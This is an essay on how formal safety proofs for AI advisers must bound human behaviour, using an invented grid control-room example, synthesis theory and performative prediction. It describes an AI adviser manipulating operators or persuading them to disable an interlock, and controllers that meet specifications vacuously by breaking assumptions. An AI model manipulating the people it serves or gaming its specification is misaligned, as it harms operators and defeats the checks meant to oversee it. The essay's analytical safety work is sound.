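# Bounding human behaviour in safety proofs for AI systems that can influence people

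## What a safety proof assumes about people

A safety proof for an AI system is a mathematical argument that the system will keep harm within a stated limit. Chip designers and the makers of some control software have long used such proofs, a practice called formal verification. A proof covers only the environment it describes, and it holds in the real world only to the extent that the description is accurate.

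For an AI system that gives advice, the environment consists largely of people who read its outputs and act on them. Most of the harm or benefit comes from what these people do, so the proof needs an assumption about how they may behave. The system's own messages can change that behaviour, a weakness that assumptions about steel or voltage don't have. For example, a limit that fits the staff of a control room today may no longer fit them after they have worked with a persuasive system for some months.

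### The three parts of guaranteed safe AI

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry describe the usual verification procedure in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016). A verification tool takes a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property, and determines whether the system has that property in that environment. If it does not, the tool usually produces a counterexample. They count human agents as a key part of the environment wherever people and machines share control.

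*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) extended this procedure to advanced AI. Its "guaranteed safe" system has a quantitative guarantee produced by three components. The world model describes mathematically what may happen after each of the AI's outputs. The safety specification states formally which outcomes, or which probabilities of them, are acceptable. In the paper's ideal case, a society would decide this by collective deliberation. The verifier checks the system against the specification within the world model. Its result may be a full proof, an upper bound on the probability of a violation, or an estimate that converges on such a bound as the computation runs longer.

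In symbols, the world model is a function W : S × A → P(Δ(O × S)). It takes a world state from S and a system action from A, and returns a set of probability distributions over the system's next observation and the world's next state. (Δ stands for "distributions over" and P for "sets of".) A policy π is the system's rule for choosing actions based on what it has observed and done so far. The specification assigns to each pair of policy and world model a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability of an accident, and the verifier computes or estimates that number. The system passes if the result lies in the permitted range.

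Without a world model, as Dalrymple and colleagues point out, a verifier can only check relations between inputs and outputs. It could prove that a chatbot never prints a certain phrase, but not that the chatbot's advice hurts no one, because the harm depends on whether the reader acts on the advice. A claim about outcomes therefore has to account for how people respond to the output.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, works from the same design. In May 2026 its director, Ammann, wrote in the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, that timely international agreement to release powerful AI only through verifying "gatekeepers" had become less likely. Funding has shifted towards tools for formal modelling, with cybersecurity as the first application. Ammann still lists decision support for energy dispatch and grid modelling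 among the later applications, where a planning tool would issue recommendations with guarantees attached. Those recommendations have an effect only if people follow them, so the question of what a safety proof assumes about people remains even in the narrower programme.

### A set of behaviours instead of a forecast

Dalrymple and colleagues propose modelling people nondeterministically instead of trying to predict them. They doubt that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that is both highly accurate and open to inspection, and say that such a model would itself amount to an artificial general intelligence. They use "nondeterministic" as in automata theory, where a machine may take any of several next steps and no probabilities are assigned to them. For each person, the world model specifies a set of possible behaviours, some of which may involve chance. The verifier must prove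 that the safety specification holds for every behaviour in this set, which is called the envelope. The proof does not cover behaviours outside the envelope.

An invented case, the control-room example, makes the difference concrete. An AI adviser sends one message per shift to the operator of an electricity grid. The operator then does one of three things: approves the adviser's plan, keeps the present setting, or overrides a protection relay, the device that disconnects a line when it detects a fault. Without the adviser, operators override the relay in at most 1 in 100,000 shifts. The claim to prove is that with the adviser they do so in at most 1 in 10,000. At three shifts a day, the first figure means one override at a given desk in about 91 years, and the second one in about nine. (Only the pooled records of many control rooms could support a figure as low as the first.)

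Suppose the world model's only prediction is that the operator approves the plan. Then no override occurs in the model, and the proof succeeds because the model omits the event that the proof should bound.

Suppose instead that the model contains one probability distribution: approval in 90% of shifts, the present setting in 9.999%, and an override in 0.001%. The claim follows again, and this time the model at least includes the danger. Researchers do build such models. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025), a survey of these methods, describes a pharmacy study that turned expert estimates of working conditions into human error rates, then computed how reliable the pharmacy's procedures were. It also lists similar work on air traffic control and on drones with human operators. This is a sensible way to compare two procedures, but a fragile basis for a guarantee, because an error in any of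 the rates directly affects the result.

The envelope requires a weaker assumption. It could contain every distribution in which the probability of an override is at most 1 in 100,000, with any split between approving and keeping. This covers both cautious and credulous operators, and only the one number has to be justified. The limit is needed because an envelope that merely lists the three actions as possible includes an operator who overrides the relay on every shift, and no adviser could pass. Allowing only the two harmless actions would let every adviser pass, but only by falsely assuming that operators never override.

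A sound over-approximation is an envelope that includes everything that can really happen, and possibly more. ARIA wants its modelling languages to make such over-approximations possible across many domains, and Dalrymple and colleagues call for them in their definition wherever they are feasible. Let H be the envelope, and suppose the verifier has shown that the probability of harm is at most c for every behaviour in H. If the real operator's behaviour lies in H, that bound also holds for the real operator. The verifier cannot establish that the real operator's behaviour lies in H, because that is a claim about people and needs evidence about them.

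Enlarging H, the set of human behaviours the proof allows for, makes the assumption about people easier to believe but the proof harder to find. Seshia and colleagues warn that over-approximate models of something like rush-hour traffic would probably yield so many spurious bug reports that verification becomes useless in practice. Yet *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop for researchers funded by the US National Science Foundation, asks designers to allow for a very wide range of behaviour. They must assume that users make errors and game the system, and must prevent harm "regardless of user behavior". Read literally, that includes an operator who overrides on every shift. The specification could instead bound the probability of harm relative to a counterfactual in which the system does nothing, an option Ammann mentions. Such a bound would count only the overrides that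 the adviser adds. But the proof would then need a limit on how many overrides a message can add, which is again an assumption about people.

Researchers have already applied the method on a small scale. In *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS*, Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025) used a simplified driving scenario as their case study. They derived coarse finite-state models of human behaviour from simulations, then solved a game to test whether an automatic controller could guarantee safety against every behaviour the model allowed. If the controller has no winning strategy, the designer refines the human model or changes what the automation may do. The same logic applies in open-ended settings, though critics doubt that the approach can reach them.

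### One envelope for all messages, or one for each

An adviser can send many different messages, and the envelope has to say something about the operator's behaviour after each of them. Let M be the set of possible messages. A response function h gives the action that a person takes after each message m in M or, where chance plays a part, the probability of each action. There are two ways to bound it:

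- Fixed envelope: h(m) ∈ H for every m in M.
- Output-dependent envelope: h(m) ∈ H(m) for every m in M.

A fixed envelope implies that no message, however well chosen, takes the operator past the common limit. Within that limit, the operator may still respond to what they read, approving after one message and refusing after another.

In the control-room example, the fixed envelope gives a one-line proof: whatever the adviser sends, the probability of an override is at most 1 in 100,000, which is less than 1 in 10,000. Because all of the safety comes from the assumption, the proof would work equally well for an adviser that sent random text or one built to cause blackouts.

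Now let the envelope depend on the message. After a routine message the probability of an override is still at most 1 in 100,000, but after a message that the relay is faulty it may be as high as 1 in 100 (both figures are part of the invention). If the adviser sends the fault message in a fraction q of shifts, the worst case over the envelope is

q × 1/100 + (1 − q) × 1/100,000.

This stays below 1 in 10,000 as long as q is no more than about 0.9%. An adviser that reports a fault in 2% of shifts has a worst case of about 2.1 in 10,000, so the claim fails. The verifier therefore has to check the adviser's policy, because the result depends on it. One could turn H(m) back into a fixed envelope that includes everything any message allows. That would be sound, but the limit would then be 1 in 100 for every shift, a hundred times what the claim permits.

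The formal definition in Dalrymple and colleagues can accommodate this. Their world model returns a separate set of distributions for each state and action, and sending a message is an action. The state can also include earlier messages, and it should, because an operator who has read thirty false alarms this month will not treat the next one like the first. Sometimes people respond more to a system's habits than to any single output, and then it is natural to define an envelope H(π) for each policy π.

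Driving researchers have measured response functions. In *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps*, Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues (2026) fitted the acceleration of human drivers in a simulator as a linear function of what an autonomous vehicle did. The drivers responded in significantly different ways to a vehicle that yielded, one that did not, and one that reacted to them. A fitted map like this is a single response function, so an envelope would need a margin around it wide enough to cover drivers the experimenters did not recruit and vehicle behaviour they did not try.

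### Evidence from before the system arrived

Researchers usually justify H with data on how people behave without the system, often because no other data exist yet. In the control room, the figure of 1 in 100,000 comes from shifts without an adviser. Those records are evidence that operators stay within H when they receive no messages, but the proof assumes that they stay within H after every message the adviser might send. If that assumption is false, the theorem is still correct but no longer guarantees that the system is safe. Unless a runtime monitor detects the departure from H in time, it may go unnoticed until there is an accident.

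Dalrymple and colleagues describe the same gap in road testing. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without the test driver stepping in, one may infer that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. But human drivers might drive more aggressively around autonomous vehicles once they are used to them, and the inference might then no longer hold. Dalrymple and colleagues use this example to argue for world models over purely empirical testing. However, a world model whose drivers are based on old traffic data has the same fault. It also fails to meet their own definition, which requires a world model to cover all potential effects of the system that bear on the specification. They add in a footnote that powerful AI is likely to create unprecedented situations, so one should assume that conditions will shift.

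They also allow for error in the world model. If it is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a property proved over n steps should hold in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. That is about 99% for a thousand shifts with an ε of 1 in 100,000. But ε is also an estimate, and if it comes from shifts without the adviser, the adviser's messages can make it wrong in the same way.

The evidence is mixed on whether drivers become more aggressive around automated vehicles. *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) uses the term "behavioral adaptation" for the adjustments people make when they deal with automated vehicles instead of human drivers. In a field experiment reviewed in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (2026), Soni and colleagues found that people near an autonomous vehicle accepted smaller gaps and followed more closely, and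 attributed this to exploitation of its defensive driving. The same review cites Millard-Ball's game-theoretic argument that if a vehicle always yields, everyone around it does best by taking the gap. However, *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* mentions researchers who attribute the reactions to drivers' trust in the technology, regardless of how the vehicle behaves, and others who propose different explanations for the patterns in road data. *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* (2025) cites field experiments in which autonomous vehicles made the surrounding traffic more stable and lowered the risk of crashes. A limit on aggressive driving would still hold if drivers became safer, but no one could have predicted the direction of the change from data on roads without autonomous vehicles.

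On Millard-Ball's account, the drivers who take smaller gaps have learned, without being deceived, that the car will yield. For the purposes of a proof, influence is any change in what people believe, want or do that the system's outputs cause. It can happen in at least three ways. Informing people means giving them true, relevant facts they lacked. Persuading them means offering reasons for a particular decision, which they can still weigh and reject. Manipulating them means getting the decision by bypassing their judgement, for example with false urgency, flattery or a threat. These categories overlap, since a careful selection of true facts can be any of the three, but the clear cases differ a great deal morally, and a designer may well want to forbid only manipulation.

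Such a ban would not repair the proof. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) believe that precise formal models can capture social systems, but in *Provably safe systems* they also expect that advanced AI will be able to manipulate humans through "persuasion, bribery or blackmail". Suppose someone managed to build an adviser that does none of these things, and one night it truthfully reports that the relay has failed its self-test. The operator, who in ten years has never had a reason to touch the relay, now has one, and the figure of 1 in 100,000 no longer describes that shift. The override may even be the right decision, but the claim in the control-room example still counts it as a failure. An author can rewrite the specification to bound damage instead of overrides. The world model must then include the condition of the relay, and it still needs an envelope for what operators do when they are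 truthfully told about it.

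## Writing an assumption about people that the system cannot break

Suppose that after a year with the adviser, operators override the relay in 1 of every 1,000 shifts. At a single desk that is about one override every eleven months, although the proved limit corresponds to one in nine years. The proof still contains no error. It shows that if the probability of an override is at most 1 in 100,000 after every message, then it stays below 1 in 10,000 with the adviser in use. In logic, an implication whose first half is false counts as true, whether or not its second half is true. A guarantee that protects no one because its assumption is false is called vacuous.

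In this case the assumption was true until deployment, when the system's messages made it false, and the proof does not rule this out. This differs from the cases where engineers rely on an assumption that was false from the start.

### Controllers that win by breaking the assumption

Computer scientists found the same flaw in reactive synthesis, where a tool builds a controller automatically. An engineer writes down an assumption A about the environment and a guarantee G that the controller must provide. The tool searches for a controller that makes "A implies G" true for every possible behaviour of the environment. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, compare this to a coach who promises a team's owners a win if no player gets injured. A coach who is about to lose can keep that promise by injuring a player in the last few minutes.

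Their technical example has two signals, a request r from the environment and a grant g from the system. The assumption has two parts: requests never stop for good, and after each request the environment sends no other until it has received a grant. The guarantee is that the system answers every request with a grant in the next step. In temporal logic the specification is

(GF r ∧ G(r → X(¬r W g))) → G(r → X g),

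where G means "always", F "at some later point", X "in the next step", and W "until, or else forever".

The obvious controller grants every request, but a controller that never grants any can also count as correct. When the first request goes unanswered, the environment either repeats it, which breaks the second part of the assumption, or waits forever, which breaks the first. The assumption is false in both cases, so the implication is true and the tool may return this controller.

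This happens because the implication is false only when A holds and G does not. Once A is false, the system satisfies the specification whatever it does. Bloem and colleagues give the example of a flight control system that must work as long as fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. If 100 or more arrive, the controller can stop serving planes altogether and still satisfy the specification.

One existing remedy requires the system to keep its guarantees at least until the environment has visibly violated the assumption. This rules out the controller that never grants. But if the engineer weakens the guarantee from "grant in the next step" to "grant eventually", the same controller is allowed again, because there is no moment at which it has definitely failed.

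Another remedy, from *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann, 2008), is to require that some environment be able to keep the assumption no matter what the system does. In the paper's simplest example, a system must hold an output on until an input arrives. The system cannot make the input arrive, so the engineer has to assume something. "The input eventually arrives" is a sensible choice. "The output eventually comes on" also makes the implication provable, but only because the system can break the assumption by leaving the output off forever. The requirement excludes this second assumption. It would also exclude the one in the request-and-grant example, because no environment can keep that assumption if the controller never grants.

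Chatterjee and colleagues also wanted the assumption to be as weak as possible, but they found that there may be no unique weakest one. In one of their examples, assuming that one particular input will arrive is enough, and so is assuming that another will. Assuming only that one of the two will arrive is not enough, because the system has to commit before it knows which. Someone writing a safety proof may therefore have to choose between assumptions even when the mathematics is complete.

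Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, leave the assumption as it is and restrict the controller. They use a maze of two three-cell rows that connect only through the middle column. A robot must keep returning to the upper left and lower right corners. The assumption is that a second robot in the maze keeps returning to the lower left and upper right corners, so it always clears the passage eventually.

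A standard synthesis tool, slugs, produced a controller that waits for the second robot to pass into the upper row, moves the first robot into the lower left corner, and leaves it there forever. The second robot can never return to that corner, which makes the assumption false. The controller therefore meets its specification even though the first robot never visits the upper left corner.

To exclude such controllers, Majumdar and colleagues add a condition they call non-conflictingness. Let L be the set of infinite runs that can occur under the controller, and A the set of runs in which the assumption holds. The condition is

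prefixes(L) = prefixes(L ∩ A).

The condition requires that, whatever has happened so far in a run, the environment can still continue it in a way that fulfils the assumption. A log of a single run cannot show whether a controller meets this condition, because it concerns continuations that the environment could have chosen but did not.

In the experiments, the standard algorithm returned a blocking controller for every size of the original maze. Blocking controllers are also much simpler. For a maze of three columns and twenty rows, the standard algorithm found one with 64 states in 21 seconds, while the new algorithm took 201 seconds to find a non-conflicting one with 5,799 states. A search that favours small or quickly found solutions will therefore tend towards ones that break the assumption, even if nobody intended it. When the second robot could jump over the first, so that blocking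 no longer worked, the standard algorithm also returned a large controller, with 3,926 states.

### Why the remedy does not cover persuasion

Bloem and colleagues advise scepticism towards assumptions about a component when a human operator does its job. Part of the work on synthesis still applies to such operators. Suppose the proof assumes that the operator reads the relay's own display before every override. An adviser could break this assumption by sending so many alarms that the operator has no time to look at the display. Requiring non-conflictingness would rule out that adviser, provided the world model includes the time it takes to read an alarm.

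Unlike a controller in a maze, which blocks its environment's moves, a speaker changes which moves the listener chooses. After any message, however persuasive, the operator can still leave the relay alone. Every history of messages therefore has a continuation with no overrides, so the adviser that raised the rate to 1 in 1,000 counts as non-conflicting. The fixed envelope also passes the test of Chatterjee and colleagues, because an operator could ignore all messages and stay within the limit. Both tests check only whether the assumption can still be kept, so they miss persuasion that makes this less likely without making it impossible.

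Even for robots, requiring only that the assumption remain possible to meet can be too weak. Majumdar and colleagues concede that their condition assumes a "maximally flexible" environment. If the second robot must go back to recharge before it can continue, a non-conflicting controller may still block the only route that robot can take. Similarly, an operator at the end of a night shift may in theory be free to question an urgent message but hardly ever do so.

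The failures also arise in different ways. The maze model contains the blocking moves, so a search within the model can find and use them. A world model with a fixed envelope contains no influence, so nothing in it leads a search to favour or avoid manipulative messages. If the developer has trained the adviser on something that influence improves, such as how often operators approve its plans, the pressure to manipulate comes from that training, and the verifier cannot detect it.

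### Stating the envelope for every message

An output-dependent envelope fixes this by bounding the operator's behaviour separately for each message or policy. The assumption is then that, after every possible history of messages, the operator's behaviour lies in the set given for that history. The adviser determines which history occurs, but it cannot affect whether the assumption is true, because the assumption already covers every history. Similarly, a table of how far a beam bends under each load stays correct whichever load someone puts on the beam.

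An accurate envelope H(π) for the adviser that raises overrides to 1 in 1,000 includes operators who override at that rate. The verifier therefore computes a worst case at least ten times the limit and does not issue the certificate.

The word "every" makes the assumption unbreakable, but only if it covers past messages as well as the current one. Otherwise an adviser could break the assumption slowly, by spending a month teaching operators that the relay is unreliable.

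Unlike the fixed envelope, this one requires its author to know how people respond to messages they have not yet received. Logs from an earlier adviser are of limited help, because that adviser chose which messages to send and when. If it reported faults mainly on nights when the relay was failing, nobody can use the logs to separate the effect of the message from the effect of the failure. Experimenters would have to vary the messages independently of the relay's condition, which would be reckless outside a simulator.

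The table becomes enormous if it has to account for what operators remember. With two kinds of message and one message per shift, thirty shifts allow 2³⁰ histories, more than a billion. No one can measure them all, so the author must replace the history with a short summary, such as the number of false alarms in the past month, and give evidence that nothing else in the history matters much. Operators also talk to one another when shifts change, so a message to one can affect how the next behaves. If it does, the envelope has to describe the whole control room.

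Finally, the verifier needs to know how often the adviser will send each message, which depends on how often relays fail. Unlike the others, this is an engineering question with decent data. Where a fact about people is missing, the author has to widen the envelope enough to allow for the uncertainty.

Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning and decision-making that Vanessa Kosoy has developed with Alex Appel, can represent environments that depend on the agent's policy. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions over what will happen after each action, instead of the single distribution in an ordinary Bayesian hypothesis. The agent picks the policy with the best worst case over the set. To represent an environment that reacts to the policy, the set contains a separate environment for each policy π, built as if the agent followed π. If the agent ever acts differently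 from π, that environment gives it an imaginary unlimited reward, which Kosoy and Appel call Nirvana. An environment with unlimited reward is never the worst case, so the worst case for an agent that follows π comes from the environments that fit what it does. In the control room, this means evaluating each adviser against its own H(π). The notation is exact, but the override rates in H(π) still have to come from evidence about operators.

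### Measuring people again after each release

After measuring H(π) and releasing the adviser, a developer has to measure people again, because they change with use. The developer then adjusts the adviser to the new data, and the adjusted adviser changes people further. Machine-learning researchers study this loop as performative prediction, which Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Performative Prediction*. Their standard example is a bank that predicts a high risk of default, charges a high interest rate because of it, and so makes the default more likely.

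Let θ stand for the parameters of the model that the bank deploys, D(θ) for the distribution of data that arises once it does so, and ℓ(z; θ) for the model's loss on a data point z. A model θ* is performatively stable if

θ* = argmin over θ of the expected value of ℓ(z; θ), with z drawn from D(θ*).

Retraining such a model on the data that its own deployment produced gives the same model back. The loop has come to rest.

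Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a stable model under a condition on three numbers. The sensitivity ε limits how much people react. If the parameters move by a distance d, the data distribution moves by at most εd in earth mover's distance, which is the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other. The smoothness β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change, and the convexity γ is a lower bound on how sharply the loss curves upward. One round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. If ε < γ/β, this factor is below 1, and retraining converges to a single stable model from any starting point.

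The result can fail if any one of the assumptions is dropped. Perdomo and colleagues construct a case where the loss is linear in θ, and so has no curvature, and retraining makes θ alternate between 1 and −1 forever, however little the data change in response to the model.

The control room shows what convergence is worth to a safety case. Let r be the number of overrides per 100,000 shifts, which is 1 without the adviser and may be at most 10 with it. Suppose the developers retune the adviser after each measurement so that it mentions the relay more often when operators have overridden it more often, and that these mentions lead to further overrides. If each override in the last measurement adds s overrides to the next, then

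r(next) = 1 + s·r.

The figures are again invented. Starting from r = 1, the recursion gives these rates:

| s | after 1 release | after 5 | after 13 | settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 4.7 | 7.7 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 2.0 | 5.3 | 10.2 | 20 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 14.0 | no bound |

If s is below 1, the rate settles at 1/(1 − s). Here s corresponds to εβ/γ, and s < 1 is the convergence condition. But the claim about overrides holds only if s is at most 0.9. At s = 0.95 the loop still converges, as the theorem describes, but to twice the permitted rate. If s is 1 or more, the formula puts no upper bound on the rate, which grows until operators override on every shift.

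Later failures are hard to predict from the early measurements. After five releases, the rates for s values of 0.9, 0.95 and 1 are 4.7, 5.3 and 6.0, all well within the limit. When s is 0.95, the first twelve releases pass and the thirteenth fails.

Telling these cases apart would also take a great deal of data. Even if no override occurs, one needs about 30,000 shifts to conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below 10 per 100,000. That is 27 years at one desk, or 100 days across 100 desks, and it has to be repeated for each release. Perdomo and colleagues face a similar data requirement. With finite samples, their guarantee for retraining requires ε to be below γ/(2β), half the earlier threshold, and the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of features measured.

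A stable model need not be the best one by its own measure either, as another example from Perdomo and colleagues shows. A model predicts the probability of an event, and publishing the prediction makes the event somewhat more likely. With one choice of numbers, the stable model predicts 75%, and the event happens 75% of the time. A model that predicts 83% makes the event happen about 77% of the time. Its prediction is wrong, but its average squared error is lower (0.183 against 0.188) because the higher prediction makes the outcome more predictable.

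*Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* raises the same problem for an oracle, an AI system that only makes predictions. A reward that makes honesty the best policy for a forecaster without influence may stop doing so once the forecast affects the outcome. In *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, Treutlein and Hudson propose removing the part of the training signal that comes from changing the outcome. This could make the forecasts accurate again, but people would still react to them.

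### Does a stable point exist at all?

Economists studied a version of this question in 1954. In *The Predictability of Social Events*, Grunberg and Modigliani asked whether a public prediction can still be correct when decision makers believe it and act on it. Herbert Simon asked the same about election forecasts, since a published forecast may draw voters to the leader or to the underdog. Both used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. Let p be the published share of the vote and f(p) the share the candidate then receives. If f is continuous, its graph runs from the left edge of a square to the right edge without a break, so it must touch the diagonal, where f(p) = p. A forecast of that p comes true.

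*Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* (1982) is an attempt to refute Simon's argument. Jordan (1980) modelled a whole economy under uncertainty in *On the predictability of economic events* and found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it draws on a very narrow class of data.

Continuity is also a real restriction. In a small example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts one half or more, and 1 whenever it predicts less. Retraining then alternates between 1 and 0 forever, and no stable point exists. Something similar could happen in a control room if a high published risk made everyone careful and a low one made them careless, so that each measurement was wrong by the time anyone used it.

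The existence of a fixed point does little to help a safety proof, though. In the recursion with s = 1, the rate cannot exceed 100,000 overrides per 100,000 shifts. With that ceiling, the function is continuous and Brouwer's theorem applies, so a correct public prediction exists, but it is that operators will override the relay on every shift.

### An envelope that survives its own release

An envelope is enough for a proof, even without a stable point, if people stay within it when the developer releases a system certified for it. In the control room, an envelope that allows every rate up to R meets this condition if 1 + s·R ≤ R, that is, if R is at least 1/(1 − s).

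When s = 0.5, an envelope of r ≤ 1, based on shifts without the adviser, is false after the first release, when the rate reaches 1.5. An envelope of r ≤ 2 remains true through any number of releases, because a rate of at most 2 leads to a next rate of at most 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2. The same method covers rates that never settle. If a control room's staff alternate between careful and careless months, an envelope that includes the rates from both is true in every month.

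The developer therefore has to measure s, which is how strongly one release affects the next measurement and matters more than the current override rate. When s is close to 1, a small error in it has a large effect on the final rate. An estimate of 0.85 implies a final rate of 6.7, which is acceptable, but if the true value is 0.95, the final rate is 20. A cautious author would therefore use an upper bound on s in the proof and reject the design if that bound is above 0.9.

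Treating s as constant also assumes that people respond to the tenth release as they did to the first. Perdomo and colleagues explicitly assume that deploying the same model at two different times produces the same distribution of data. In *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out that the environment in this basic setting has no memory and reacts to each model as if it were the first. They also describe an extension in which the environment has a state that carries over. Operators do have a memory, and experience might make them warier of the adviser, so that s falls, or so used to following it that s rises. A proof that covers many releases needs a bound that holds in both cases.

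Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024) showed in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* that retraining can reach a stable point for a broader class of problems when the algorithm also uses data from earlier rounds. But pooling the same data to check a safety limit would be a mistake, because the early measurements describe people whom the system had hardly influenced yet. When s = 0.95, the average of all fourteen measurements up to the thirteenth release is about 6 overrides per 100,000 shifts, but the actual rate has already passed 10 by then.

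## Testing whether the worst case leaves the system anything useful to do

An author who doesn't know how people will respond to a message has to widen the envelope. The widest envelope contains every possible response to every message, so it is certainly true and needs no experiment to defend it. But the proof must then hold even for operators who do the worst possible thing after each message, which leaves the adviser with nothing useful to say.

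### Eighty-one operators

Suppose the adviser in the control room can send four messages: silence, "all readings normal", "please approve the plan" and "the relay may be faulty". The operator can approve the plan, keep the present setting or override the relay. A response function assigns one of these actions to each message, so there are 3⁴ = 81 response functions. The proof has to cover all of them, as if they were 81 different operators.

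This envelope is so wide that every adviser, even one that never sends anything, fails the absolute specification "no override". After any message, including silence, 27 of the 81 operators override, because fixing the response to that message leaves three choices for each of the other three messages (3³ = 27).

A comparative specification, which counts only the overrides that the adviser adds, looks like the natural repair. For each operator, a message may lead to no more harm than silence would have. Silence passes, since it cannot do worse than itself. For any one of the other three messages, the 81 operators divide like this:

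| After silence | After the message | Operators | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| safe action | safe action | 36 | met |
| safe action | override | 18 | violated |
| override | safe action | 18 | met |
| override | override | 9 | met |

The message causes 18 operators to override and prevents another 18 from doing so. A proof must hold for every operator in the envelope, so the overrides prevented don't make up for those caused. The message therefore fails, and silence is the only option that passes.

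The result does not depend on the small numbers. With n messages and k actions, b of them harmful, the number of response functions that violate the comparative specification for a given message is

b · (k − b) · kⁿ⁻².

This count is above zero whenever at least one action is harmful and at least one is safe. Dividing it by the total number of response functions, kⁿ, gives b(k − b)/k², which does not depend on n and equals 2/9 here.

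Of the 81 operators, all but the one who always overrides have at least one safe message, after which they leave the relay alone. But no single message is safe for all of them, and the adviser has to choose without knowing which operator it faces. Averaging over the operators instead of taking the worst case doesn't help. If all 81 count equally, the probability of an override is one third after every message, including silence, so the average gives no reason to prefer one message to another. Any weights that favoured one message would already include an assumption about how people respond.

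Nor does it help much to trust the old records for silent shifts and assume nothing about the rest. Let the probability of an override after silence be at most 1 in 100,000, and let the operator do anything at all after the other messages. If the adviser speaks in a fraction q of shifts, the worst case is

q + (1 − q)/100,000.

To keep this within 1 in 10,000, q can be at most about 9 in 100,000. At a single desk, that lets the adviser speak about once in ten years. Even that allowance is generous, because operators who are used to warnings may take the adviser's silence as an all-clear, which they could not do if there were no adviser.

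### Assumptions, scripts and interlocks

A designer who wants the adviser to speak more often than that has to add something, such as an assumption about responses. Suppose there is good evidence that the message "all readings normal" never causes an override, so that anyone who overrides after it would also have overridden after silence. This excludes 18 of the 81 response functions, and the message passes the comparative test for the remaining 63.

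In a model this small, the assumption restates the conclusion. A proof contributes more when there are steps between the two, such as working out how often relays fail, how the adviser mixes its messages over a month, or what an override does to the line. The earlier calculation had such a step. It combined two assumed override rates to show that the adviser's policy could report a fault in at most 0.9% of shifts, a limit that could not be derived from either rate alone.

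Restricting the messages achieves nothing by itself, although designers often think of it first and it seems to avoid psychology altogether. If the designer deletes two of the four messages and keeps silence and "all readings normal", there are 3² = 9 response functions, and the message still violates the comparative specification for 2 of them, so the share is again 2/9. Even a system that can say only one word can fail in this way, because the model allows someone to respond badly to that word.

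A short list of permitted messages reduces the number of responses that need evidence. If the system can send three messages besides silence, the developer needs three sets of experiments, or somewhat more if the order of the messages matters. Free text of just 40 characters, using 26 letters and a space, allows about 10⁵⁷ messages. Nobody can test them all, so a developer who permits free text needs a general theory of how people respond to text. Restricting the messages makes it easier to justify an assumption about responses, but the developer still has to make one.

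The remaining option is to make every human action harmless. An interlock is a device that physically prevents an action unless certain conditions hold, like the one that stops a microwave oven from running with its door open. If an interlock blocks every override, none of the operator's three possible actions can cause one, so b is zero in the formula and all four messages pass for all 81 operators. The proof would hold whatever the adviser said, even if it insulted the operator.

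Real interlocks sometimes fail. Suppose this one lets through at most 1 in 10,000 attempts. The worst operator attempts an override on every shift, so the probability of an override is at most 1 in 10,000 per shift, which is what the claim allows. This bound holds whatever the operator's character, training or trust in the adviser, provided that the operator makes only one attempt per shift and the adviser's outputs cannot reach the interlock's electronics. To enforce the first condition, the interlock should lock after a blocked attempt.

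This is the most solid option, but it also takes the most away from the operator. Overriding the relay is occasionally right, for instance when the relay has failed, and an interlock that blocks all overrides then does harm. A better design would allow an override only when the relay fails its self-test. If the claim then counts only unwarranted overrides, false alarms from the self-test use up part of the limit. With a false alarm in 1 of 20,000 shifts, the interlock may let through no more than about 1 attempt in 20,000, instead of 1 in 10,000. Both rates describe equipment, so engineers can measure them on a test bench.

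An interlock also protects only against the actions its designer listed. If the adviser convinces an operator that the interlock is faulty, the operator may phone a technician and ask to have it removed, and the technician may agree. The model must therefore include that phone call among the possible actions. In a closed plant, it may be feasible to list what people *can* do, which is easier than predicting what they will choose. No comparable list exists for someone who reads medical or financial advice at home, and hardly any of that person's possible actions could be blocked anyway.

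### The paralysis objection

A commenter raised the same problem, without the counting, when Dalrymple and colleagues announced their paper in May 2024 on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for safety researchers. The commenter had seen no plausible case for a safety specification that was both sufficient and achievable. They expected that a system required to act conservatively under many candidate specifications at once would be paralysed, either doing nothing or holding the world on whatever path the specifications rate as least harmful. In the control room, the second outcome might be an adviser that permanently keeps every line at half load so that no relay ever needs to trip.

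The commenter proposed mental influence as the test case, asking what specification would allow a system "to radically change my ideas" but not allow the commenter "to be driven insane". Formal definitions of boundaries, an approach Dalrymple had mentioned, seemed achievable to the commenter but insufficient, because they do not separate the influences a person would welcome from those they would not. A conversation that overturns someone's politics and one that ruins their judgement both reach them as words on a screen.

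Dalrymple agreed that the approach is most likely to fail by producing a system that does nothing. But he thought some valuable and ambitious tasks could probably be specified in a way that avoids this. His example was robots that install solar panels without hurting animals or irreversibly affecting existing structures, and that talk to people only through a highly structured script. He conceded that such tasks might not be enough to end the period of acute risk from AI.

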